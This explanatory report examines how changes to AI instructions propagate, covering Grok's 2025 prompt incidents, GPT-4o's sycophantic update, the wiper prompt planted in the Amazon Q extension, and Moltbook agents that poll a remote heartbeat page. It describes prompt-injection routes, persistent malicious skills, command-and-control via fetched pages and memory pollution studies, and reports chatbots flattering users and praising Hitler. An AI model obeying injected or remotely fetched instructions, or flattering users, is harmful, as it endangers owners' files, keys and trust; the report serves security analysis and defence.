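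- immediate release: 1% × 1,000 = 10 broken machines on average
- staged release, broken machines: 1% × 10 = 0.1 on average
- staged release, compromised machines: 1,000 × 0.1% × 7.56 = about 7.6 on average

Staging loses slightly fewer machines than immediate release, 7.7 against 10. If attackers worked twice as fast, staging would lose about 15 and immediate release would be better. These rates are invented, and the comparison treats a broken machine and a compromised one as equally bad and gives no extra weight to losing the whole fleet at once.

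An operator could release ordinary updates in stages and keep a faster route for emergencies, but CrowdStrike had a fast route for configuration files and used it every day for routine work. The company now releases these files in stages too, and customers can choose to receive them early, with everyone else, later or not at all. Meyers warned that customers who wait will lack the latest information about threats, and said CrowdStrike could not override their choice in an emergency.

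## Central instruction changes in AI products, 2025

Chatbot providers usually place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt in its Claude apps gives the model current information, such as the company's latest products, and encourages certain behavior, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic edits this prompt from time to time, and the edits apply across the apps.

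Retraining a model takes far more work than editing its prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers train a base model on good sample answers, score the answers it then generates, and adjust it towards the kind that score well. The company then tests the new model and installs it on its servers. A prompt edit changes only the text given to the model. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that such an edit can change a chatbot's behavior quickly without a full update.

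Like a chatbot whose system prompt has been edited, an agent that fetches Moltbook's page gets new text while its model stays the same. But the agent gets the text only when it polls, and the website may have no connection to the company that made the model. A chatbot's provider doesn't have to wait for a poll, because its own servers attach the prompt. In either case, as with retraining a model, one change alters every copy that depends on what was changed.

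### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X in 2025. Users of X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public.

In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt instructing it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to an xAI cofounder quoted by Fortune (2025). Users, who could read Grok's prompts, pointed out the line, and xAI removed it.

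At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, such as what a baseball player earned or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI later said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

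Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours. Cheddar reports only that they seemed to have stopped by the next day. Nearly two days after the change, xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

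Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house. xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update changed code that supplies the bot's instructions and accidentally restored a set that xAI had retired. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

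To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions to see what changed. They blamed three lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. When users posted extremist remarks, Grok responded with similar remarks.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. By xAI's account, however, the problem was more that Grok followed its instructions, which told it to reflect the tone of the post. In either case, someone reading those instructions beforehand could easily have thought them harmless.

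xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress in August that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter, quotes Lim as saying that other services using the model were unaffected. If that is right, a few lines of text were enough to turn a working chatbot into one that praised Hitler.

xAI may not have named all the prompt lines responsible. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the company had also changed its published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that directive on July 8, the day it shut down the bot. Its explanation did not list the directive among the causes and gave no figures from the experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much the directive contributed.

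The July failure got past all the controls that xAI had promised in May. Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and he recommended publishing each one automatically when it goes into use. The promised review covered edits to the prompt, but the fault came from a change to other code, which the prompt's reviewers may never have seen. As for the monitoring team, xAI said it noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8". If that means between 6 a.m. and noon, the instructions had already been active for 7 to 13 hours, and the bot ran for another three to nine hours.

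That month, lawmakers asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). In a letter replying to a different group of lawmakers, Lim said the company had since deleted the old instructions and added more testing before release.

Few other companies let outsiders check their prompts. Willison (2026) described Anthropic in April as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products, a description that leaves out xAI. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

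### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

A few weeks before Grok's May incident, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behavior could be a risk to mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

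The fault came mainly from training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement when tested separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

Before release, the company's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material without live users, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it.

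A bigger trial would probably not have helped, because the test measured approval and the model's fault was flattery, which tends to win approval. Suppose 55% of people prefer the more flattering of two answers. The faulty model would get about 550 votes in a trial with 1,000 comparisons and about 55,000 in a trial with 100,000, and the larger trial would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

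The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for flattery in particular. OpenAI trusted its metrics over their impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. The company did not clearly see that something was wrong until Sunday, well after the update had reached everyone. A staged release would have limited the damage only if OpenAI had held the early stages for several days and watched for flattery.

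Late on Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt edit was a partial repair, since the model still had the behavior it had learned in training, but OpenAI could make the edit within hours of recognizing the fault. Users received both repairs, like the faulty model, without installing anything.

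An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, first gave a different explanation. He wrote that the company had launched the model with a system message that had unintended effects, and that it had found an antidote. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts and found that the old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, which closely resembles one of the lines xAI blamed in July. OpenAI later blamed training in a much fuller account, and the company probably would not have replaced the whole model if a prompt edit had solved the problem. Still, the instruction may well have made the flattery worse.

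After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before each launch, let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the metrics look good, and announce even small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

More testing doesn't catch every problem. On April 16, 2026, after several weeks of internal testing, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make answers shorter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers investigating users' complaints ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed that the new line lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

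Two earlier changes to Claude Code had also caused problems, for different users at different times. Their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, which was hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately. If a change might make the model perform worse, the company will also release it gradually and wait to see the effects.

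### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

On July 17, 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the extension that adds its coding assistant, Amazon Q, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. An outsider had inserted a prompt into the extension that instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

The extension's source code was public, and anyone could propose a change to it. A person who claimed responsibility told reporters that they had submitted a change on July 13 and received administrator access. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token that Amazon's build system used, which had overly broad permissions. The token let the attacker add code directly to the project, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in the next version.

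Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times by then, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). That total covers every version since Amazon first listed the extension, so it does not show how many people had version 1.84.0.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running and that no customer's systems were changed. The attacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, also described the actual risk as low, but the attacker said they could have done much more damage with the same access. By both AWS's and the attacker's accounts, the code failed because of its own flaw. Amazon's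 checks had not stopped it from reaching customers.

Amazon learned of the problem from security researchers. It replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. On July 23, hours after 404 Media's report, Amazon published a notice saying that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change. By July 25, it had revised the notice to say that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension.

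### Repairing a product the provider runs

The times in this table run from when each change went live. xAI has not said exactly when it learned of the May incident, nor has Amazon said exactly when it learned of the altered extension.

| Incident | Cause | Time to detection | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | An employee's prompt edit that avoided review | Probably a few hours | A few hours, or up to about a day |
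| Grok, July 2025 | A code update that brought back old instructions | About 7 to 13 hours | 16 hours, when xAI disabled the bot |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training changes that together encouraged flattery | About three days | Over three days for the prompt edit, about five for the full rollback |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An access token with too many permissions | At most six days | At most six days for a new version, longer for copies already installed |

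The table lists an employee as the source of the May edit because xAI promised to stop its employees from making such changes, but the company never named anyone.

People noticed obvious faults sooner. Grok posted its replies in public, where anyone could see that a reply about South Africa did not answer a question about baseball. ChatGPT flattered users in private conversations, and many of them liked it. The prompt in Amazon Q had no visible effect, so someone had to read the code to find it.

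xAI and OpenAI could make their repairs quickly because they ran their products on their own servers. xAI switched off its bot on X for everyone at once, and OpenAI changed its prompt overnight. Both companies could also be sure that the old instructions were gone once they had replaced them. Amazon could withdraw version 1.84.0 so that nobody else installed it, but the malicious code stayed on customers' computers until they updated. It also had to warn people who had made their own modified copies of the extension.

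The operator of a site like Moltbook has even less control over the agents that follow its instructions. The operator can correct the page, but cannot shut down an agent on someone else's computer, see what the agent did after reading the faulty version, or delete what the agent copied into its own files. The company that supplies the agent's model might be able to refuse the agent's requests.

Owners of independent agents have some protection from a provider's mistakes. Anthropic does not apply its chat prompt updates to the API, the service that programmers use to build Claude into their own software. The three faults in Claude Code also did not affect the API. An agent built on the API takes its instructions from its owner, unless the owner has it fetch them from a website.

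## Moltbook and OpenClaw: agents told to fetch and follow a web page, early 2026

Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which lets people talk to their agent through an ordinary messaging app. By January 30, 2026, the project was two months old and had been renamed twice, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw, and more than 114,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison noted that some users had bought a separate Mac Mini for the agent to protect their main computer, but still connected the agent to their private email.

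Moltbook opened to these agents in late January. Its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, used two existing OpenClaw features, skills and the heartbeat, so an agent could join without its owner installing new software.

### How an agent joined

An OpenClaw skill is a zip file containing instructions that the agent carries out with the tools it already has. The heartbeat repeats some of this work on a schedule. According to Shapira and colleagues, it runs every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the owner logs in through an Anthropic account. If nothing on the agent's local checklist needs the owner's attention, the agent replies with a set phrase, which OpenClaw discards.

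An agent joined Moltbook in these steps:

1. The owner sent the agent a link to Moltbook's skill file and asked it to follow the instructions there.
2. The agent saved copies of Moltbook's files, including the skill file, a heartbeat file and a guide to private messages.
3. The agent registered an account and received an API key, a secret code that identified it to Moltbook. The owner claimed the account through a link and a public post on X.
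4. The agent added a line to its own checklist, telling it to fetch Moltbook's heartbeat page at intervals and follow it.

The saved heartbeat file showed an owner only Moltbook's instructions from the day the agent joined, since the agent followed the live page from then on. Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* notes that private messaging, unlike most of the site's functions, required a human's approval.

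### Four hours or 30 minutes

Moltbook shortened the fetch interval from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, so published accounts give different figures. A copy of the skill that someone republished on ClawHub still had the 30-minute interval when the registry audited it on May 10.

Agents that had joined in January may not have switched to the new interval on February 5. Each agent's own checklist contained the interval, so a new figure on Moltbook's site would have had no effect until the agent or its owner updated the checklist. Both intervals were probably in use for some time. An agent that woke only once an hour couldn't visit every 30 minutes, regardless of the interval in its checklist.

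Owners could also ignore Moltbook's schedule. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used a custom heartbeat file that all its agents shared and ran every 20 minutes. Each agent completed about 400 sessions in a week. The 30-minute figure is therefore the interval Moltbook requested, and actual intervals varied.

### Who could change an agent's behaviour

An agent's initial instructions came from its owner. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules in local Markdown files, some owners in detail and others loosely. It concludes that a Moltbook agent was more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. But once the owner had accepted the recurring fetch, other people could add to those instructions.

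| Who | What they could change | When it reached the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | The agent's local files, including the line about Moltbook | At the next wake-up |
| Moltbook's operator | The heartbeat page | At the next visit to Moltbook |
| Anyone who controlled the domain name or the hosting | Where the address led, or what the server sent | At the next visit to Moltbook |
| Another Moltbook user | A post or comment | When the agent happened to read it |

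An intruder on the web host had the same power over the agent as the operator did, because the agent could not tell them apart. The checklist line included no step for checking a signature or comparing the page with an earlier version. Socket's *moltbook* (2026), an automated security audit dated February 13, found no malicious code in the skill but warned that anyone able to alter the remote content might be able to make an agent take unauthorized actions.

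Willison had given his warning two weeks earlier, when Moltbook's front page listed 32,912 agents. He had no evidence that anyone had broken into the site or that its owner meant to betray the users. He thought the newest models were better at refusing malicious instructions but still "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". He had not dared to install OpenClaw himself.

### What the operator's edits did

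Moltbook's operators rewrote their instructions, though no one has shown that they had hostile intent. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's three instruction files from January 30 to March 5 and found six changes, on matters such as spam, the rules for new members and how often agents should visit. The researchers compared activity on the site before and after each change, usually over seven days.

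They conclude that agents' behaviour was "downstream of three markdown files", but they overstate how well some of their figures support this. On February 14 the operators told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotions in the site's general community, and crypto posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. But crypto's share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Posts on other subjects therefore fell by about 79%, so most of the drop in crypto posts must have had some other cause.

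The limits on new agents raise a similar problem. From February 8, an agent could make at most three posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, and nearly all the remaining actions were posts. A limit of 20 comments does not explain why new agents almost stopped commenting. On February 11 and 12, accounts posted in bulk. Total posts reached 148,897 a day, while comments fell below 10,000. Many of the new accounts probably existed only to post.

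The redesign of the heartbeat page around March 1 is better evidence, because it mainly changed what the agents read. The new version included the sentence "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and posts fell from 33,868 a day to 17,616, about what one would expect if many agents obeyed. However, the data covered only four days after the change and included no group of agents that kept the old page, and the number of posts had more than doubled the week before.

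Agents didn't act on everything they read. The skill file had long encouraged them to upvote good posts, with little result. When the operators made upvoting an explicit step in the heartbeat page, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that habits such as a flattering tone persisted through all six changes, and they attribute these habits to the underlying models.

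### Posts that arrive with the instructions

The heartbeat page also sent agents to Moltbook's feed, where they read posts and comments that anyone with an account could have written. A post could contain a prompt injection, text that causes an agent reading it to follow someone else's instructions. Zenity, a security company that later ran its own campaign to measure this, points out that Moltbook did not separate social content from guidance for the agent.

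The agent received the operator's page and a user's post in the same visit. The owner's checklist included an order to follow the page, but nobody had ordered the agent to obey posts, so an attacker who wrote one had to get the model to mistake it for an instruction. A model that never made that mistake would be safe from hostile posts, but it would still follow a hostile heartbeat page unless it recognized a particular request as harmful.

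Every agent that kept to the routine fetched the heartbeat page, but a post reached only the agents that came across it. Popular posts could still reach many agents, and Zenity saw agents repeat and rephrase posts unprompted, which spread them further.

Snyk's *moltbook* (2026), another automated audit, lists two separate risks, one from public content that the agent reads and one from a remote page that controls it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to label about 2.5 million posts and comments, and it put 7.2% in a category for scams, privacy leaks and similar abuse. These labels are rough because the researchers extended them automatically from about 44,000 posts that people had checked.

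A malicious post could also gain the authority of an owner's instructions. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes how an agent might copy such a post into its local heartbeat file. At later wake-ups, the agent would read the copied text as its owner's wishes, with no sign of where it came from. Irregular adds that checklist items are short and leave little room for the caveats that might have made the agent suspicious. An attacker would control one agent at a time this way, unless many agents copied the same post.

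### The exposed database

The day after Willison's warning, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Schlicht had said publicly that he had AI write all of the site's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces the exposure to one missing setting. The site's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, included a key to the database. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about who may see each row, but Moltbook had not set any.

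The researchers could read:

- API keys for 1.5 million registered agents
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to other services, such as OpenAI's

They could also edit any post on the site, and proved it by changing one. A stranger could have put new text into a post that many agents were already reading. That text would have carried no more authority than any other post, but it might have reached more agents than a post from a new account.

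Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31. Moltbook closed off the most sensitive tables at 23:29, but posts remained open to editing until 00:44. The final fix came at 01:00, three hours and 12 minutes after first contact. This timeline doesn't show how long the database had been open before then, or whether anyone else had used it. At least one other person, the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly, had found the flaw.

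A stolen Moltbook key gave control of an agent's Moltbook account, but no access to the computer where the agent ran or to its owner's email. The keys to other services in the private messages were more dangerous in that respect. Early reports could give the impression that outsiders could take over the agents themselves, but 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* says in its opening paragraph that control meant posting anything under an agent's name. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out Social Media for AI Agents Is a Security Nightmare* likewise describes control over an agent's interactions on Moltbook.

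No published evidence shows that anyone altered the heartbeat page. Wiz's account does not mention the instruction files, so it leaves open whether they were stored in the database. The archived copies contain no hostile version, but they are too sparse to rule one out. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only 12 copies of the heartbeat page from about five weeks, roughly one every three days, which could miss a brief change. The attackers who tampered with AOMEI's files later that year restored the originals within ten minutes.

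The database also showed that the number of accounts was a poor measure of the fleet's size. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and anyone could register more with a simple script. Many accounts may never have had an agent that fetched the page. Over 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 accounts that posted at least once, and some of those were people or scripts.

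### MoltX and the "wake-up" skill

Other services for agents used similar channels, and one of them, MoltX, had more ways to deliver instructions. MoltX advertised itself as Twitter for AI agents and had more than 31,000 registered agents. According to sebayaki's *I Audited MoltX's Skill File. It's an AI Agent Trojan Horse*, MoltX told registered agents to download its skill file every two hours and overwrite their saved copy. Every reply from its server also included guidance for the agent, whatever the agent had asked for.

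An owner could open the saved file and see the current instructions, although each download erased the previous ones. Guidance inside a server's replies is harder to control. It reaches an agent whenever the agent uses the service, so a change can spread faster than the two-hour interval, and pinning the skill file to one version would not stop it. MoltX's guidance may well have been only documentation to help models use the service correctly.

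sebayaki's most serious charge concerned money. MoltX required agents to link a cryptocurrency wallet, and its file suggested a fixed place on the owner's machine to store the wallet's private key. sebayaki warned that a later change to the instructions could ask every agent to send in its key. Around the time sebayaki's own agent joined MoltX, someone drained one of its wallets, and sebayaki put the transaction that enabled the theft three minutes after the agent installed the skill.

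sebayaki acknowledges that none of this proves MoltX took any keys. Two events three minutes apart can have separate causes. sebayaki also found it suspicious that the agent linked an existing wallet when the file suggested creating a new one, but language models often depart from instructions that nobody has changed. The post also promoted PumpClaw, sebayaki's tool for launching cryptocurrency tokens, which is another reason for caution. The post's description of the channel is more useful than sebayaki's suspicions about the theft because it quotes MoltX's file.

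On February 5, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal described a skill called "wake-up" that invited agents to join a collective consciousness. Its report *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) explains that the skill installed a heartbeat file for the agent to process every four hours. Each time, the agent contacted an outside website, uploaded pieces of text and collected any new instructions. The skill also told agents to recommend it to others, and the site counted the recruits.

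The skill looked to VirusTotal like an art project or a social experiment, but VirusTotal called the website a command-and-control server, like a botnet's. The term fits the mechanism, since the site's owner could have changed the instructions at any time, but it isn't evidence of intent. Unlike Moltbook, the skill involved recruiting, which could add agents whose owners had never heard of the project. VirusTotal did not publish a count of the agents that joined.

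The same report describes "devinism", a skill that presented itself as the first AI religion. It put reminders into files that OpenClaw loads every time the agent runs, so an agent could keep following the skill after the owner deleted it. Similarly, deleting the line about Moltbook from an agent's checklist might not remove all of Moltbook's instructions if the agent had copied any into its other files.

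### Meta buys the channel

On March 10, 2026, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook (Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026)). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that the deal was to close in mid-March, with Schlicht and Parr starting at Meta's AI research unit on March 16. A Meta spokesperson praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents and promised "innovative, secure agentic experiences".

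The sale gave Meta the power to write instructions for agents whose owners had agreed to take them from someone else. It was lawful and public, and nothing suggests that Meta meant the agents any harm, but an owner who didn't follow technology news could have missed it. The address in each agent's checklist stayed the same, so owners did not have to do anything for the change to take effect. Signed updates would not have revealed the new ownership, since a buyer normally acquires the signing keys with the business.

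The agents seem to have carried on as before. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a collection of 78 days of activity on the site, found no visible break in the number of posts or comments around March 10. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* reports that Meta let existing users continue but indicated that this might be temporary.

Moltbook soon asked owners to agree to new terms. Digital Today, citing Business Insider's report of March 16, says the terms made users fully responsible for what their agents did and set a minimum age of 13. *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026), in an update of March 17, quotes a post on X saying that the site also cancelled every agent's API key, and that owners had to accept the terms and pass a check that they were human to get a new one. If the post is right, owners could not keep their agents posting without learning that something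 had changed.

However, cancelling the keys would not have stopped agents from fetching instructions. An agent needed its key to post, but anyone could read the heartbeat page, which is how the Wayback Machine could archive it. An agent whose owner ignored the new terms could have kept reading Meta's version of the page and following any instructions that did not require a key.

A log published by ChatBotKit, a company that hosts agents, shows something close to this. An agent fetched version 1.12.0 of Moltbook's skill file and read 25 posts, but the site blocked everything it tried to write until the agent's owner completed a setup step. The log is undated but must be later than February 25, when version 1.11.0 appeared. The block may have had nothing to do with Meta.

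Nobody has published a dated copy of the heartbeat page from after the sale. The last one that Zerhoudi and colleagues describe is from March 5, five days before Meta's announcement. Snyk's audit of March 19 found that the skill still instructed agents to fetch and follow remote files, and the ClawHub copy still did so on May 10. But both audits examined copies of the skill in public registries, which can stay unchanged long after the original site changes. They show that new users could still install a skill with the recurring fetch two months after the sale, but they don't show what Meta's server sent to the agents that fetched the page.

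## Measurements of agents that poll for instructions, 2026

The danger of a bad instruction page depends on how many of the agents that fetch it follow its instructions. A botnet's bots carry out every command they receive. If 990 of 1,000 agents ignored a bad page, whoever wrote it would have far less power than a botnet's operator.

The cleanest test would change the instruction page for a random half of a fleet and compare the two halves. Nobody seems to have published such a test on agents with real owners. The 2026 studies measured parts of the problem, such as how agents respond to other users' posts and what they remember afterwards.

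### Harmless links on Moltbook

For *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, researchers at Zenity Labs published posts on Moltbook with a link to a web page that only recorded its visitors. They wanted to know how many agents on the site were active and whether posts could steer them. In under a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries; 468 of the addresses were in the United States and 72 were in Germany.

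The researchers first tested draft posts on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. These agents mostly ignored posts that resembled simple prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Posts that read like ordinary discussion did better. Zenity Labs calls the results consistent but gives no rates for individual models.

Opening a link is a small step for an agent already browsing a website. Zenity Labs argues that an attacker could have used the same method to do far more harm. This is plausible because the linked page could have contained further instructions, but the campaign did not test whether agents would follow them. An agent that opens a link may still refuse to send its owner's files to a stranger.

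Zenity's posts also reached agents much less reliably than the operator's heartbeat page. Spam filled the main feed so quickly that a new post stayed visible for five to ten minutes by one Zenity Labs estimate and less than a minute by another. An agent polling every 30 minutes would see a post that stayed visible for ten minutes one time in three, and one that stayed visible for one minute one time in 30. Zenity could not count the agents that read a post and ignored it, so it could not calculate a response rate.

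The number of agents is uncertain too. Zenity Labs reports over 1,000 agents in its results but "hundreds" in its conclusion. It counted IP addresses, a method that overstated the size of the Torpig botnet nearly sevenfold but can also undercount, because several agents can share one address. Zenity Labs considers its count a lower bound because many active agents may never have seen a post.

Even if the count was several times too low, the true number would be far below the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook had registered. Zerhoudi and colleagues found more than 15,000 accounts active per day in early February. Of 53,809 accounts with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the 40-day data collection ended. Some of those agents may have kept reading the site.

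### What agents remember after a correction

An agent can repeat a false claim long after the claim has disappeared from the website where the agent read it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), using MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook that they built from the site's open-source code. They ran five OpenClaw agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, each with a different personality in its instruction file.

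During a heartbeat, each agent read a post that made a false recommendation but gave the agent no orders. The researchers then asked the agent for advice on the same subject. Their nine scenarios covered software versions with known security flaws, invented financial products with hidden weaknesses, and academic papers that do not exist.

In the first experiment, the agents got the question immediately, in the same session. The agent with the "bold" personality had the highest misleading rate, 61%, when a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it. The "skeptical" agent was misled in 17% of its runs, and the average for all five agents was 47%. All five used the same model and read the same posts, so the personality an owner writes can greatly affect how uniformly a fleet responds. Letting the agents search the web lowered the average only to 44%.

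The second experiment tested long-term memory. After the agent read the post, the researchers asked it to save what it had learned, with prompts ranging from a casual hint to an explicit request to update its memory file. They then started a new session and asked for advice. A third experiment repeated this with the false post among 19 harmless ones. The table gives results without web search.

| Request to save | Saved the claim, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved the claim, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
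|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit request to update the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The 91% rate for saving false claims and the 76% rate for later influence therefore describe the worst case. In a more realistic feed, they fell to 29% and 18%, and agents whose users asked for nothing saved none of the false claims. The samples were also small. Five agents and nine scenarios make 45 runs per row, which fits the published percentages. At that size, 17.8% is eight runs. The lower figures for the direct instruction in the crowded feed may well be due to chance.

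Correcting the original post would not have removed what the agents had stored. OpenClaw ran heartbeats in the same session as the owner's conversation, so text from a website entered the same context as the owner's words. When an agent saved a claim, its note often did not reliably record the source. OpenClaw loaded the memory file at the start of the next session, and the agent could treat the claim as something it already knew. Even if the agent later read a corrected post, nothing would link the correction to the old note.

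The software scenarios show that a public correction may help little, because official warnings about the flawed versions were already online. After the strongest request to save, agents recommended a flawed version in 12 of 15 runs without web search and in nine when search was available. The agents chose whether to search, and some that did still trusted the post.

If a bad page reached 1,000 agents before its operator restored the good one, and the rates from the crowded feed applied, about 89 agents would store the false claim after casual hints from their owners, and 44 would give bad advice because of it. With explicit requests, the figures would be 289 and 178. The rates for an instruction page could be higher, because agents are told to follow it, or lower, because owners may rarely ask their agents to save anything.

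Zhang and colleagues tested the version of OpenClaw released on January 24, 2026. A fix proposed on February 16 removes from the session's record any heartbeats that had nothing to report, but the researchers say it leaves the shared session in place. The study used a single model both to run the agents and to judge whether their answers were misleading. The researchers checked a sample of the judgments by hand, but the model could still miss some of the agents' mistakes if it is prone to the same errors, which would make the published rates too low.

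### Why remote control needs both persistence and fetching

A false note in an agent's memory gives an attacker influence but not continuing control. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) use the word "promptware" for prompts that work like malware. They divide an attack into seven possible stages, from getting the text into a model's context to the harm itself. In one stage, command and control, the attacker keeps sending new orders.

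Command and control requires persistence, meaning that the attacker's instructions survive between sessions, and an application that fetches untrusted text from the internet. Instructions that only persist don't change after they arrive. The false claims in MissClaw lasted, for example, but changing one would have required getting the agent to read and save another post. If the application fetches instructions without keeping them, they last only until the session ends, and the attacker must rely on the agent returning.

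An agent with a stored order to keep fetching the same page works like a bot in a polling botnet, which regularly checks a server for commands. Among the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues reviewed, the first working demonstration of this kind of control dates from October 2024. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) showed in controlled tests that instructions could also spread by themselves between agents on different frameworks, through files that the agents reread on a schedule.

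An attacker normally has to plant an instruction telling agents to keep fetching a page. Moltbook's users had already put one in their agents' checklists, so an attacker would only have needed to take over the page.

### When Moltbook went offline

Moltbook shut down after its exposed database was discovered. Before it reopened on February 3, its operators reset every agent's key, and each owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Li treated the shutdown as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some subjects differently from others.

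The agents' collective activity depended on one server, so agents with different owners, on different computers, all lost their connection. Reopening the site did not reconnect them, because each agent then needed attention from its owner, just as each computer that CrowdStrike's file had crashed needed individual attention. The agents could presumably still do other work for their owners, since OpenClaw ran on the owners' machines.

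The length of the shutdown is less clear. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the paper's start and end times, 17:35 UTC on January 31 and 13:25 UTC on February 3, are almost 68 hours apart. Elsewhere Li dates the shutdown to February 1, which would fit 44 hours and would place it after Wiz's first warning to Moltbook. On either date, the site should have had no activity on February 2, yet Li's data include 101 comments from four accounts that day.

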